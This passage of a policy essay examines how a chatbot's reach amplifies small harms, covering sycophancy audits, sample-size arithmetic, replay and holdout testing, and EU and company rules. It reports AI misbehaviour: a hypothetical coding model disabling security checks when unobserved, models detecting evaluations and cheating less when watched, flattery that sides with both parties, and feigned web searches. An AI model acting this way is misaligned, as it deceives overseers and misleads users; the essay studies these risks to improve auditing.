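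Suppose a developer wants to clear a town's forest, and 1,000 residents ask the same chatbot to write their letters to the council about it. The chatbot makes each letter slightly more favourable to the developer, so the council concludes that the public doesn't mind and approves the plan. The town loses its forest because of small changes to many letters.

This link is an argument, though, and the Claude data doesn't test it. The researchers could only examine individual conversations, so they couldn't see whether anybody lost influence over an institution. Two of the four researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the two papers aren't independent support for each other.

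### Would people notice and push back?

People usually object when their society is heading towards disaster. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both accounts for including feedback that makes problems worse but leaving out feedback that corrects them. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers demanded rules on AI during their contract dispute in 2023. Countries also regulate AI differently, so Jedlička thinks a uniform worldwide decline is unlikely.

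This is a fair criticism, but protest doesn't always correct the problem. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived, and also warns against survivorship bias, since only societies that survived can draw comfort from their history.

People are much less likely to push back when they like what harms them. Claude users gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, and some ChatGPT subscribers fought to keep GPT-4o. A factory worker who loses a job to a machine knows something bad has happened, but a user whose chatbot always takes their side may think they've found someone who understands them. Jedlička expects some people to defend AI for reasons like this, so the public could split into opposing camps instead of correcting the problem.

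Visible failures are easier to fix. OpenAI withdrew its most flattering update within days, and xAI removed the instruction that made Grok talk about South Africa. But a harm can become harder to see as more people are exposed to it. Rose observed that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers comparing people with and without lung cancer would conclude that it was a genetic disease, because the only remaining differences would be in how susceptible people were. If nearly everyone used the same chatbot, researchers comparing users would likewise find that some were more vulnerable than others, and could miss what the chatbot was doing to all of them.

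Competition between companies should help too, because different models make different mistakes. Suppose five equally popular chatbots each have an independent slant of the same typical size. Their average slant is typically smaller by a factor of √5, a reduction of about 55%. Competition doesn't reduce the slant if the chatbots all lean the same way, as they did in the Japanese election experiment. Companies also compete for users' approval, so competition could make flattery worse.

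Finally, harms to different people don't cancel out the way opposite shifts in opinion can. If one person wrongly stays in an abusive marriage and another wrongly leaves a good one, both are worse off.

### Institutions as a safety margin

A more general reply is that institutions can stop many individual mistakes from becoming a disaster. A newspaper can correct a false rumour, and a court can order a recount. In the emergency line example, hiring enough staff to answer 1,200 calls a day would solve the problem without changing the chatbot.

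Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, defend a version of this view. They expect AI to transform society, but they think the pace at which people and organisations change will limit its speed. They see institutions as an important source of stability that also needs serious reform. They want other defences besides making models behave as intended, and they consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

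Their view is a useful correction to scenarios in which nothing stops a bad model from ruining society. However, organisations that are slow to adopt AI offer less protection from harm that comes from a model's reach than from other kinds. A hospital may take years to approve an AI system for diagnosis, but its patients can already ask a chatbot about their symptoms, and more than a billion people use chatbots every week.

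Institutions also fail as a safeguard if they make the same mistakes as everyone else. A newspaper can't correct a chatbot's error if its fact-checkers ask the same chatbot. Kulveit and colleagues add that using one institution to fix another can just move the problem. A government that polices chatbots for bias might protect people from a company's slant, but it would also gain a lot of power over what they read.

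So resilience depends on keeping some institutions independent of the models they are meant to check. That may be expensive, since a newspaper that doesn't use the chatbot would probably need more staff to check as many claims.

### When a dangerous model is also popular

Harm that comes from a model's capability doesn't need many users, but wide use can make it much worse. Suppose a capable coding model has learned in training to switch off security checks that slow it down, but only when nobody seems to be testing it. Its developer finds nothing wrong and releases it, and 10,000 companies use it to maintain their software. If criminals discover the missing checks at one company, they can look for the same weakness at all the others.

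In this case, the flaw is dangerous because the model can change important software, and reach determines how many places it can do this. The harm is also correlated, meaning that many companies can be hit at the same time. Suppose there are enough security specialists to help 200 companies a week. If 1 in 1,000 of the 10,000 companies had an unrelated break-in each week, the specialists would have ten to help. If criminals attacked all 10,000 at once, the last companies would wait almost a year for help.

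The risk is greater if the same model helps run essential services. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is becoming integral to US critical infrastructure faster than people are learning to protect it. Counting users could miss this danger almost entirely, because 20 engineers who use a model to control a water company's pumps can affect a million households.

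## How should audits look for harms that are rare or small for each user?

An audit is a systematic check of a model for faults, by its developer or by outsiders. Suppose an update makes a chatbot confirm one more delusion in every 5,000 conversations. An auditor who reads 1,000 conversations will probably notice nothing. Suppose instead that the update makes every user slightly less likely to phone a sister after a quarrel. The auditor could read a million conversations and find nothing wrong. A larger sample would catch the delusions, but auditors could detect the drop in phone calls only by comparing people who got the update with people who didn't.

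### How many conversations a test needs

If a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* randomly chosen conversations contain no example of it is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. In the Claude study, 0.076% of conversations had severe reality distortion potential. For a test of 1,000 conversations, the chance of finding none is:

*(1 − 0.00076)^1,000 ≈ 0.47*

Nearly half of all such tests would find nothing. A 95% chance of finding at least one case takes about 3,900 conversations, or roughly 3 divided by *p*, the share of conversations in which the harm occurs. By the same rule, a test of 1,000 conversations that finds no cases only makes rates above about 0.3% unlikely. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 300,000 cases a day.

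One bad conversation doesn't show that an update made things worse, since the old version has some too. To compare two versions with rates *p₁* and *p₂*, an auditor needs about this many conversations from each:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²*

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. Detecting a rise from 0.076% to 0.10% takes about 240,000 conversations per version. That many conversations would produce about 182 cases from the old version and 240 from the new one, and the gap of 58 would typically vary by about 20 through chance.

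Real audits need even more conversations because classifiers make mistakes. If the classifier also wrongly flags 0.1% of conversations from each version, the number needed rises to about 510,000. Conversations from the same user also tend to be similar, so it's better to sample one per user.

Auditors need far fewer conversations if they sample from topics where harm is likely. About 8% of Claude conversations about relationships had moderate or severe potential for distortion, and detecting a rise from 8% to 10% takes about 3,200 conversations per version. But this works only if auditors know which topics to check. An audit of relationship conversations would miss an update that made the model give terrible tax advice.

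### Forecasting behaviour that no test has shown

Some behaviour is so rare that even 510,000 conversations wouldn't contain it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such behaviour from a much smaller test. They measure each question's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model misbehaves when it answers that question. A model might answer a question safely 999 times and badly once, so one safe answer is weak evidence that it will always answer that question safely.

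With more questions, the riskiest one tends to be riskier. An invented example shows the pattern:

| Number of questions | Elicitation probability of the riskiest one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

The probabilities are 10 to the power of −8, −4, −2 and −1, so the exponent halves each time the number of questions grows tenfold. Jones and colleagues turn each probability into a score, *−ln(−ln p)*. If the pattern holds, the score of the riskiest question rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. They can calculate the probability of any particular answer directly from the model, without asking a question 100 million times.

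The forecasting method was tested on requests for dangerous information and on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. For the dangerous requests, it used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 questions would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a developer feel safe.

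A factor of ten is still a wide margin: if the forecast is 1 in 100, the true rate could be anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk can be high even when no single question is very risky. If people ask a million questions that each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

The forecasts assume that test questions and users' questions come from the same mix and differ only in number. This is doubtful for a popular chatbot, because people ask new things as they discover what a model can do, and those who want to misuse it adapt their requests. The largest deployments in the experiments were also only about a thousand times the size of the tests, so a forecast for billions of messages has to extrapolate much further than anyone has checked.

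Later work has mostly improved the measurements that go into such forecasts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) build an unsafe version of a model that gives harmful answers much more often, then correct for the difference. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer 1 time in 10, and the original is 100,000 times less likely to give it, the original's rate is 1 in a million. The auditor can work this out without sampling a million answers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes another way to estimate the probability of individual rare events, which could be used in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. Auditors still need realistic questions with all of these methods.

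### Shifts too small to see in a transcript

Forecasting the worst answer doesn't help much with mild flattery, which is common and mostly harmless in any one conversation. The best way to measure its effects is probably a randomised holdout, in which the company keeps a random group of users on the old version while everyone else gets the new one. If the two groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the update is the likely cause.

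Small effects need large groups. For an average on a survey scale, each group needs about:

*16 × (standard deviation / shift)²*

In the three-week flattery trial, satisfaction with real-world social interactions was 0.19 points lower in the flattered group than in the neutral one, on a 7-point scale. If people's answers typically differ from the average by 1.2 points (the standard deviation), detecting that shift takes about 640 people per group. Detecting a shift a tenth as large takes 100 times as many, or 64,000 per group. Few universities could recruit that many people, but they would be a tiny fraction of a large chatbot's users.

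The comparison also has to last long enough. In the earlier calculation about persuasion drift, each weekly conversation moved a person by one point and the total levelled off at five. A one-week test would find a shift of 1 point, a four-week test about 3, and a twelve-week test 4.7. A short test would instead exaggerate an effect that wears off as people get used to the chatbot.

Long holdouts are hard to interpret when models change often. OpenAI had four GPT-5-series deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. A six-month holdout would have to skip several updates, so it would measure their combined effect without showing which one was responsible.

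Averages can also hide harm. Flattery can push people in opposite directions without moving the average, so auditors should also compare how far each person's views changed. Averages can also make harm to a small group hard to detect. If an update harms only 2% of users, by half a standard deviation each, the average shifts by 0.01 standard deviations, which takes 160,000 people per group to detect. If the auditor could identify the vulnerable 2% beforehand, 64 of them per group would be enough.

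The company's choice of measures matters as much as the number of people. OpenAI later wrote that its A/B tests of the flattering GPT-4o update lacked the right signals to show the problem in enough detail. Better measures would include how often people see their friends, whether they make up after a quarrel, and how many factual questions they get right. A company could also ask people a month later whether they regret acting on the chatbot's advice. Their answers would still be opinions, but by then they would know what happened.

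As a separate precaution, a company can release an update in stages, to 0.1% of users, then 1%, then 10%, and check for problems before each step. This limits how many people are exposed to a fault that shows up quickly. The update that made GPT-4o flatter users reached everyone in only two days, which left little time to react. But even a month-long rollout wouldn't reveal a dependence that takes six months to develop, so the company also needs a holdout.

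Outsiders rarely know whether companies already have such evidence. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) lists questions that policymakers and others could ask them. These include whether a company has tested how sycophantic and non-sycophantic behaviour affect growth and paid subscriptions, and whether it has compared short sessions with longer ones that use memory.

Even a perfect holdout misses some effects of reach. People on the old version still read articles and argue with friends who use the new one. If views drift across the whole country, both groups may drift too, and comparing them will understate the effect.

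### What each kind of audit gets wrong

Fixed question sets are the cheapest tool, and they make versions of a model easy to compare because every version gets the same questions. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" are a strong example because they come from real messages that made earlier models misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI checked how well these prompts predicted behaviour after release. The prompts correctly predicted the direction of change in only seven of the 13 cases where the real rate of some disallowed content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

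The main error is treating hard questions as typical ones. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, unsafe answers about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the challenging prompts but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies in real use.

Replaying past traffic does better on this. Williams and colleagues took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details, and cut each off after a user message. The new model then wrote the next reply, and another model graded it. They used about 1.3 million conversations in all. This method got the direction right in 12 of the same 13 cases.

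It was much less accurate at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, only 11 of its 20 category forecasts were better than assuming no change from the previous model. It forecast that 10.6 replies per 100,000 would encourage emotional reliance, slightly below the previous model's actual rate of 12.6, but the rate was 32.1. Over a billion replies, that is 215,000 more than forecast. The worst error was for cases where the model used the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, which were 21 times as common as predicted.

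Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay system and the real product, not from changes in what people asked. Williams and colleagues calculate that if the replay system had matched the product perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They say they have since fixed a mismatch they suspect was the main cause.

Two other limits are harder to fix. A million replayed conversations have less than a 10% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Each replay also covers only one reply, so it doesn't show how the user would have responded to the new model. In early experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates. That is reassuring for most categories, but I doubt the result holds for flattery that builds up over weeks.

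Simulated long conversations fill part of this gap, because one model plays the user and responds to whatever the chatbot does. Kirgis and colleagues ran 20-turn tests this way and found GPT-4o much worse than GPT-5. Businesses use simulations too. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank runs batches of 100 simulated customer conversations in under ten minutes before it tries a new customer-service agent on real people. The main source of error is the difference between the simulation and real use. Nubank's version leaves out delays and lasting changes to accounts, for example, and a simulated user of a companion chatbot has no real friendships that the chatbot could damage.

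Analyzing real logs, as the Claude study did, avoids invented users, but when events are this rare, false alarms are the main worry. Logs also have gaps. The ChatGPT data that Williams and colleagues used left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, everyone who had opted out of sharing data, and temporary chats, which someone with an embarrassing problem may well choose. Logs of a new model exist only once people are using it, so analyzing them can limit harm but can't prevent all of it.

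Outside researchers usually have no logs. Williams and colleagues tested a substitute, WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. That is accurate enough to spot a large problem, but the conversations are old and come from people who knew others would read them.

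Some outside evaluators are now getting closer access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, lists Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as organisations that will work inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model comes too late, and that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model.

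This is an improvement on sending questions from outside, but six weeks is too short to measure slow harms. Auditors can find out in that time that a company never measures loneliness, but they can't measure it over half a year.

### The app and the API can behave differently

Outside researchers mostly test models through the API, because it lets them send thousands of questions automatically. The public mostly uses apps, which can add system prompts, memory and safety filters. In a November study, *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) tested whether the means of access affects sycophancy. They cite a review of 113 sycophancy studies, 96% of which relied mainly on APIs.

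Researchers gave four chatbots the same accounts of personal conflicts from Reddit, through both the API and the consumer website. One set had 1,000 posts whose writers the community had judged to be at fault. GPT-4o judged whether each answer validated the writer, softened its criticism, or accepted the writer's framing. The other set had 1,000 conflicts, each told once from each person's side. A chatbot counted as morally sycophantic if it told both people that they weren't at fault.

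| Chatbot | Sycophantic answers through the API | Sycophantic answers on the website |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek | 68.3% | 60.5% |

These figures combine all four measures. Both the level of sycophancy and the models' ranking differ between the API and the website. Claude was the least sycophantic of the four through the API but the second most on the website, while DeepSeek went from most sycophantic to third. On one measure, DeepSeek changed much more than its combined figure shows, clearing both sides of the same conflict 82.3% of the time through the API and 43% on the website.

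An outside auditor therefore can't test the API and add a standard correction. This is even clearer from the earlier study by Kirgis and colleagues, in which GPT-4o gave more overt praise through the API than in ChatGPT, and GPT-5 gave about the same amount in both. That study used long conversations and a different definition of sycophancy, so the two results don't contradict each other.

The percentages warrant some caution because validating someone's feelings can be good manners, and a Reddit verdict isn't a moral fact. Klem and Peters also couldn't tell which feature of the websites caused the differences. But the differences remained when they ran every question three times on the websites, and telling both sides of a conflict that they aren't at fault is hard to defend as politeness.

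Auditors should test the product that people use. Klem and Peters published software that automatically types questions into chatbot websites, although a company's defences against bots can interrupt it. They asked each question in a new conversation, so auditors still need to test accounts with months of memory.

### Models that recognise a test

A test is less informative if the model recognises it as a test. OpenAI's Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, write that models often recognise an evaluation, guess what it is testing, and occasionally behave differently as a result. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American ones within a few months. More broadly, the UK AI Security Institute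 (2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, reports that its pre-release tests indicate that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. Hsu and Arnesen compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose improved its results, and telling it a wrong purpose made them worse.

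A small experiment on a newer model found a larger effect. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating on the task fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's barely changed. peralice calls the result, which covers one task, very tentative. The result may also fit the OpenAI finding, since the line hinted at what the benchmark measured.

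Both studies concern models that carry out tasks, so they don't show that chatbots hide flattery from auditors. But a chatbot could learn to criticise the poster of a typical Reddit dilemma and still flatter someone who describes a similar quarrel in their own words. Replay has an advantage here because replayed conversations are harder to tell from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of each kind of traditional test as a test, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

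### An audit plan for one update

Suppose a company has a chatbot with a billion weekly users and wants to release a friendlier version. An audit could go like this:

1. Two months before release, the company writes down which harms it will measure and what results would stop the update. It includes severe reality distortion, emotional reliance, siding with users in conflicts, and political slant. Two people separately label 2,000 conversations, mostly on risky topics, to find out how often the classifier is wrong.

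2. Testers put 1,000 personal conflicts to both versions, told from each side, along with several hundred political questions. They use the app as well as the API, and some of their accounts have months of saved memory.

3. The company replays 510,000 past conversations, one per user, with both versions. Running the old version through the same system matters because faults in the replay should affect both and partly cancel out. It adds a few thousand extra conversations about relationships, then publishes its forecasts.

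4. Simulated users hold long conversations with both versions over several sessions. Clinicians read the worst ones, looking for replies that get more extreme as the user does.

5. The update goes to a random 0.1% of users, or a million people, for two weeks, then to 1% and 10%. At each step, the company compares two million conversations from each version. It continues only if the results rule out a rise in severe reality distortion of more than 0.01 percentage points. Merely failing to find a rise wouldn't be enough, since a small enough test would nearly always pass.

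6. Another million randomly chosen users keep the old version for six months. The company surveys them and a similar group on the new version before the release and after one, three and six months. It asks about friendships, recent quarrels, regretted decisions and political views. If only a tenth of people answer every survey, it has to invite 640,000 from each group to get 64,000 complete sets of answers.

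7. An outside team chooses some of the survey questions, tests the app from accounts that the company can't identify, and gets the results at the same time as the company. If people on the old version are doing better after six months by more than the agreed margin, the company withdraws the update or retrains the model, even if users like the new version more.

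## How do laws and company safety policies take reach into account?

A company could carry out a six-month audit like this one voluntarily, but the law or its own safety policies might also require one. Most of those rules depend on what a model can do or what kind of product it is, and only a few on how many people use it.

### Reach in the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of models that pose *systemic risk*. They must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and notify the European Commission, the EU's executive. The law links this kind of risk to reach in several places, but not quite consistently.

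Recitals 110 and 111 of the EU AI Act both mention reach, though recitals only explain a law and don't create duties. According to Recital 110, systemic risks increase with both a model's capabilities and its reach. Under Recital 111, a model should count as systemic if it has high-impact capabilities or if its reach gives it a significant impact on the EU market. A chatbot with mediocre capabilities would therefore count if it had enough users. But the sentence in Recital 111 that sets out these criteria begins with the claim that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities.

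Article 3(65), which is binding, defines systemic risk more narrowly, as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to things like public health and fundamental rights. Read literally, the definition takes a model's reach into account only if the model is already very capable.

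Annex XIII of the AI Act lists seven criteria that the Commission must consider when it decides whether to designate a model. Five concern things like the model's size, its training and its test results. The other two concern reach:

- whether the model has a high impact on the EU market due to its reach, which the Commission must presume once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it
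- the number of registered end-users, with no threshold

A business user could be a two-person bakery or a bank with 50,000 employees, so 10,000 business users could mean very different numbers of people.

The rule about computing power is much simpler. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual additions or multiplications). According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will, and can then try to show that the model is an exception.

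No number of users creates a similar duty. Having 10,000 business users creates only a presumption about the model's impact on the market, and the Commission must still decide to designate the model. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

A company whose model is designated for reach alone might also have a decent case for challenging the designation in court. Annex XIII lets the Commission designate a model with "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models, which supports designation for reach. But the company could reply that the definition of systemic risk requires high-impact capabilities, which its model lacks.

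### Has the EU designated a model for its reach?

As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have designated any model on grounds of reach. Article 52 requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but it doesn't seem to have published one yet, so outsiders can't easily check.

The Commission has also put off work that would make such a decision easier. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported that an internal document had moved the criteria for designating models down the list of priorities for the year. The review of the computing threshold remained a priority, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, summarises the law as regulating general-purpose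 models "according to their capabilities", which seems to be a fair description of how it has worked so far.

Ignoring reach matters less while the computing threshold is low, because the models behind the largest chatbots may exceed it anyway. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission hadn't committed to doing so.

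If the European Commission raised the AI Act's training-compute threshold for systemic risk tenfold, a model below the new threshold could fall outside the systemic-risk rules even if it powered a chatbot with a hundred million European users. The rules would then cover the model only if the Commission designated it because of its reach.

### A proposal to count users every month

The study by Röttger and colleagues for the JRC includes a plan for making reach usable as a criterion. It would work like this:

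1. Any company that hosts general-purpose models for more than a certain number of people has to report. The threshold would be in the thousands of users, which the researchers expect would cover hundreds of companies.
2. Every month, each of these companies sends the regulator a spreadsheet with one line per model. It gives the number of registered users, the number of internet addresses of unregistered users, and the number of API users. A user counts only after sending more than a set number of requests, so that people who try the model once don't count.
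3. The regulator adds up the figures for each model across all the companies that host it.
4. If the total passes a second threshold, probably in the millions, the model's reach becomes a relevant factor in deciding whether it poses systemic risk.

The third step matters most for open models, which anyone can download and host. Suppose the second threshold is 3 million EU users, and three companies host the same open model for 1.4 million, 1.2 million and 900,000 people. None of them reaches the threshold alone, but their user counts add up to 3.5 million. The true total is a bit lower if some people use more than one host. Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to be negligible, though it could matter for a model this close to the threshold.

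Nobody knows yet where the thresholds should be, because there is very little public information on how many Europeans use each model. The researchers therefore suggest collecting reports for several months before setting the thresholds.

The European Commission (2025) published this as one of six studies from a pool of outside experts, with a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily reflect the Commission's position. The researchers leave open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand such reports.

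Those who proposed counting users have doubts about the idea themselves. One is that it would extend requirements to companies with weaker models, which would have to spend money on compliance. It could also distract from what some people consider the most critical dangers, those of the most capable models.

Another is political, because some governments see bias and discrimination as social questions rather than technical ones. The EU's digital rules already cause conflict with the United States. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google in a competition case. A decision that an American chatbot is politically slanted would probably provoke an even stronger reaction.

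The last doubt is whether regulators have enough qualified staff. The Commission's AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, with 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Soares quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, who thinks the office should concentrate its limited staff on the few companies with the most capable models. This is a good argument against making hundreds of companies file reports that nobody has time to read, but a weaker one against examining the five or ten most popular models, since many of them probably come from the same few companies.

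### What the Code of Practice covers

Even if the Commission designated a model for its reach, the resulting duties might not fit the problem. Details of those duties are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it. Meta hasn't, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

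Röttger and colleagues examined the third draft, which required companies to assess four risks. The researchers classed all four as risks from frontier capabilities. Discrimination and harm to democracy were on a secondary list. Some of the draft's duties, such as protecting a model's parameters from theft, did not address bias, but most were general enough to cover it. For example, a company had to write a report on each model's risks and could include tests for political slant.

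The final Code, from July 2025, keeps the emphasis on capability. Its four risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation is the closest to a harm from reach, since it covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour across large populations. The Code also still lists the numbers of business users and end-users as factors that can contribute to a risk.

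But "strategic" suggests that somebody has a plan. The word clearly covers a campaign that uses a chatbot to spread lies, but probably not a chatbot that flatters people because its training rewarded approval. A company could therefore assess harmful manipulation thoroughly without ever measuring whether flattery makes its users apologise less after a quarrel.

The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation applies to systems of any size, so small companies are not exempt. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the ban as covering systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in harmful ways. Mild flattery is unlikely to meet that standard.

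### Laws that count users

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), does depend on reach. It places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to come under these rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*).

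The European Commission has designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The designation requires showing that ChatGPT is popular, but not that it is especially capable. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, and must then assess and reduce systemic risks to things like elections, fundamental rights, children, and users' physical and mental well-being. These risks are much closer to the harms of a popular chatbot than the Code's four risks are.

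However, the designation may not cover most of what people do with ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the relevant figure is the 159.1 million people who use its search function. This is more than three times the threshold, but only part of ChatGPT's European audience. The chatbot didn't need to search the web to answer Maya's question about whether she had been fair to her sister, so the law might not apply to that conversation.

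OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for counting the chat function as one. They also argue that the law lets regulators examine how the model selects and ranks information more generally. If the Commission takes a narrower view, the DSA will do more about slanted answers to news questions than about flattery or dependence.

The designation should also make ChatGPT easier for outsiders to study. OpenAI will have to undergo independent audits, and approved researchers will be able to request data to study systemic risks. AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group, is already using this right to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. It isn't clear whether researchers will get data as sensitive as samples of conversations, but even results from OpenAI's own experiments would help.

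China's thresholds are much lower. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. The draft required a provider to carry out a security assessment and submit it to the authorities if it reached 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The monthly threshold is 450 times lower than the DSA's, so it would cover a moderately successful companion app. A lower threshold for companions than for search engines makes sense if each user is more likely to become dependent.

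### Laws about companion chatbots

Some laws apply to a kind of product regardless of how many users it has. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. It excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service. An operator must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, and must tell people they are talking to an AI if they could reasonably think otherwise. An operator that knows a user is a minor must also remind them to take a break at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue.

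These duties are the same for an app with 5,000 users as for one with 500 million. That seems right for harms that are serious for each person affected. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to hurt themselves is just as dangerous to that teenager however many other people use it.

The approach works less well for harms that are hard to see in any one conversation. A procedure for suicidal thoughts wouldn't have helped Maya, and the law doesn't cover a slant of one percentage point in political answers. A regulator also can't write separate rules for every kind of product that might flatter people, since tutors, search engines and coding assistants can all do it.

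### What company policies do about persuasion and dependence

The large AI companies have their own policies on which dangers could stop them from releasing a model. These policies mostly concern capabilities, and the companies disagree about whether to include persuasion.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, treated persuasion as one of its main categories of risk. If a model still scored "high" after safeguards, OpenAI couldn't release it. In April 2025, nine days before it began rolling out the flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI announced that it had dropped persuasion from the framework. Under the new version, OpenAI couldn't block a model's release for being extremely persuasive. The company said it would address persuasion in other ways, such as by banning the use of its models for political campaigning.

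The criteria in the 2025 version make it hard for gradual harm to qualify. A risk must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The harm from the chatbot in the earlier example, which cost its users a total of about $1.25 billion a year, would meet neither criterion.

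Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse its manipulative abilities to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The company must then review whether its safeguards are adequate before releasing the model to the public, and that review can block the release. But the threshold only covers deliberate misuse, so a mild slant that nobody intended wouldn't reach it, even in a model with a billion users.

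Anthropic considered including persuasion in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy but left it out because it thought researchers didn't yet understand the danger well enough. Anthropic tests its models for sycophancy, but under that policy a bad result didn't trigger any of the safeguards that a dangerous biological capability would.

In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for all its future models, along with mental health emergencies other than suicide. The emotional reliance tests check for replies that encourage an exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations, automated grading rated 97% of the updated GPT-5's replies acceptable, up from 50% for the August version.

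This is progress, but the announcement didn't include a pass mark. OpenAI had already released the version that scored 50%, and nothing in the announcement would stop it from releasing another like it. After the flattery scandal, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with a model's personality, but that leaves the decision to the company, which also wants more daily users.

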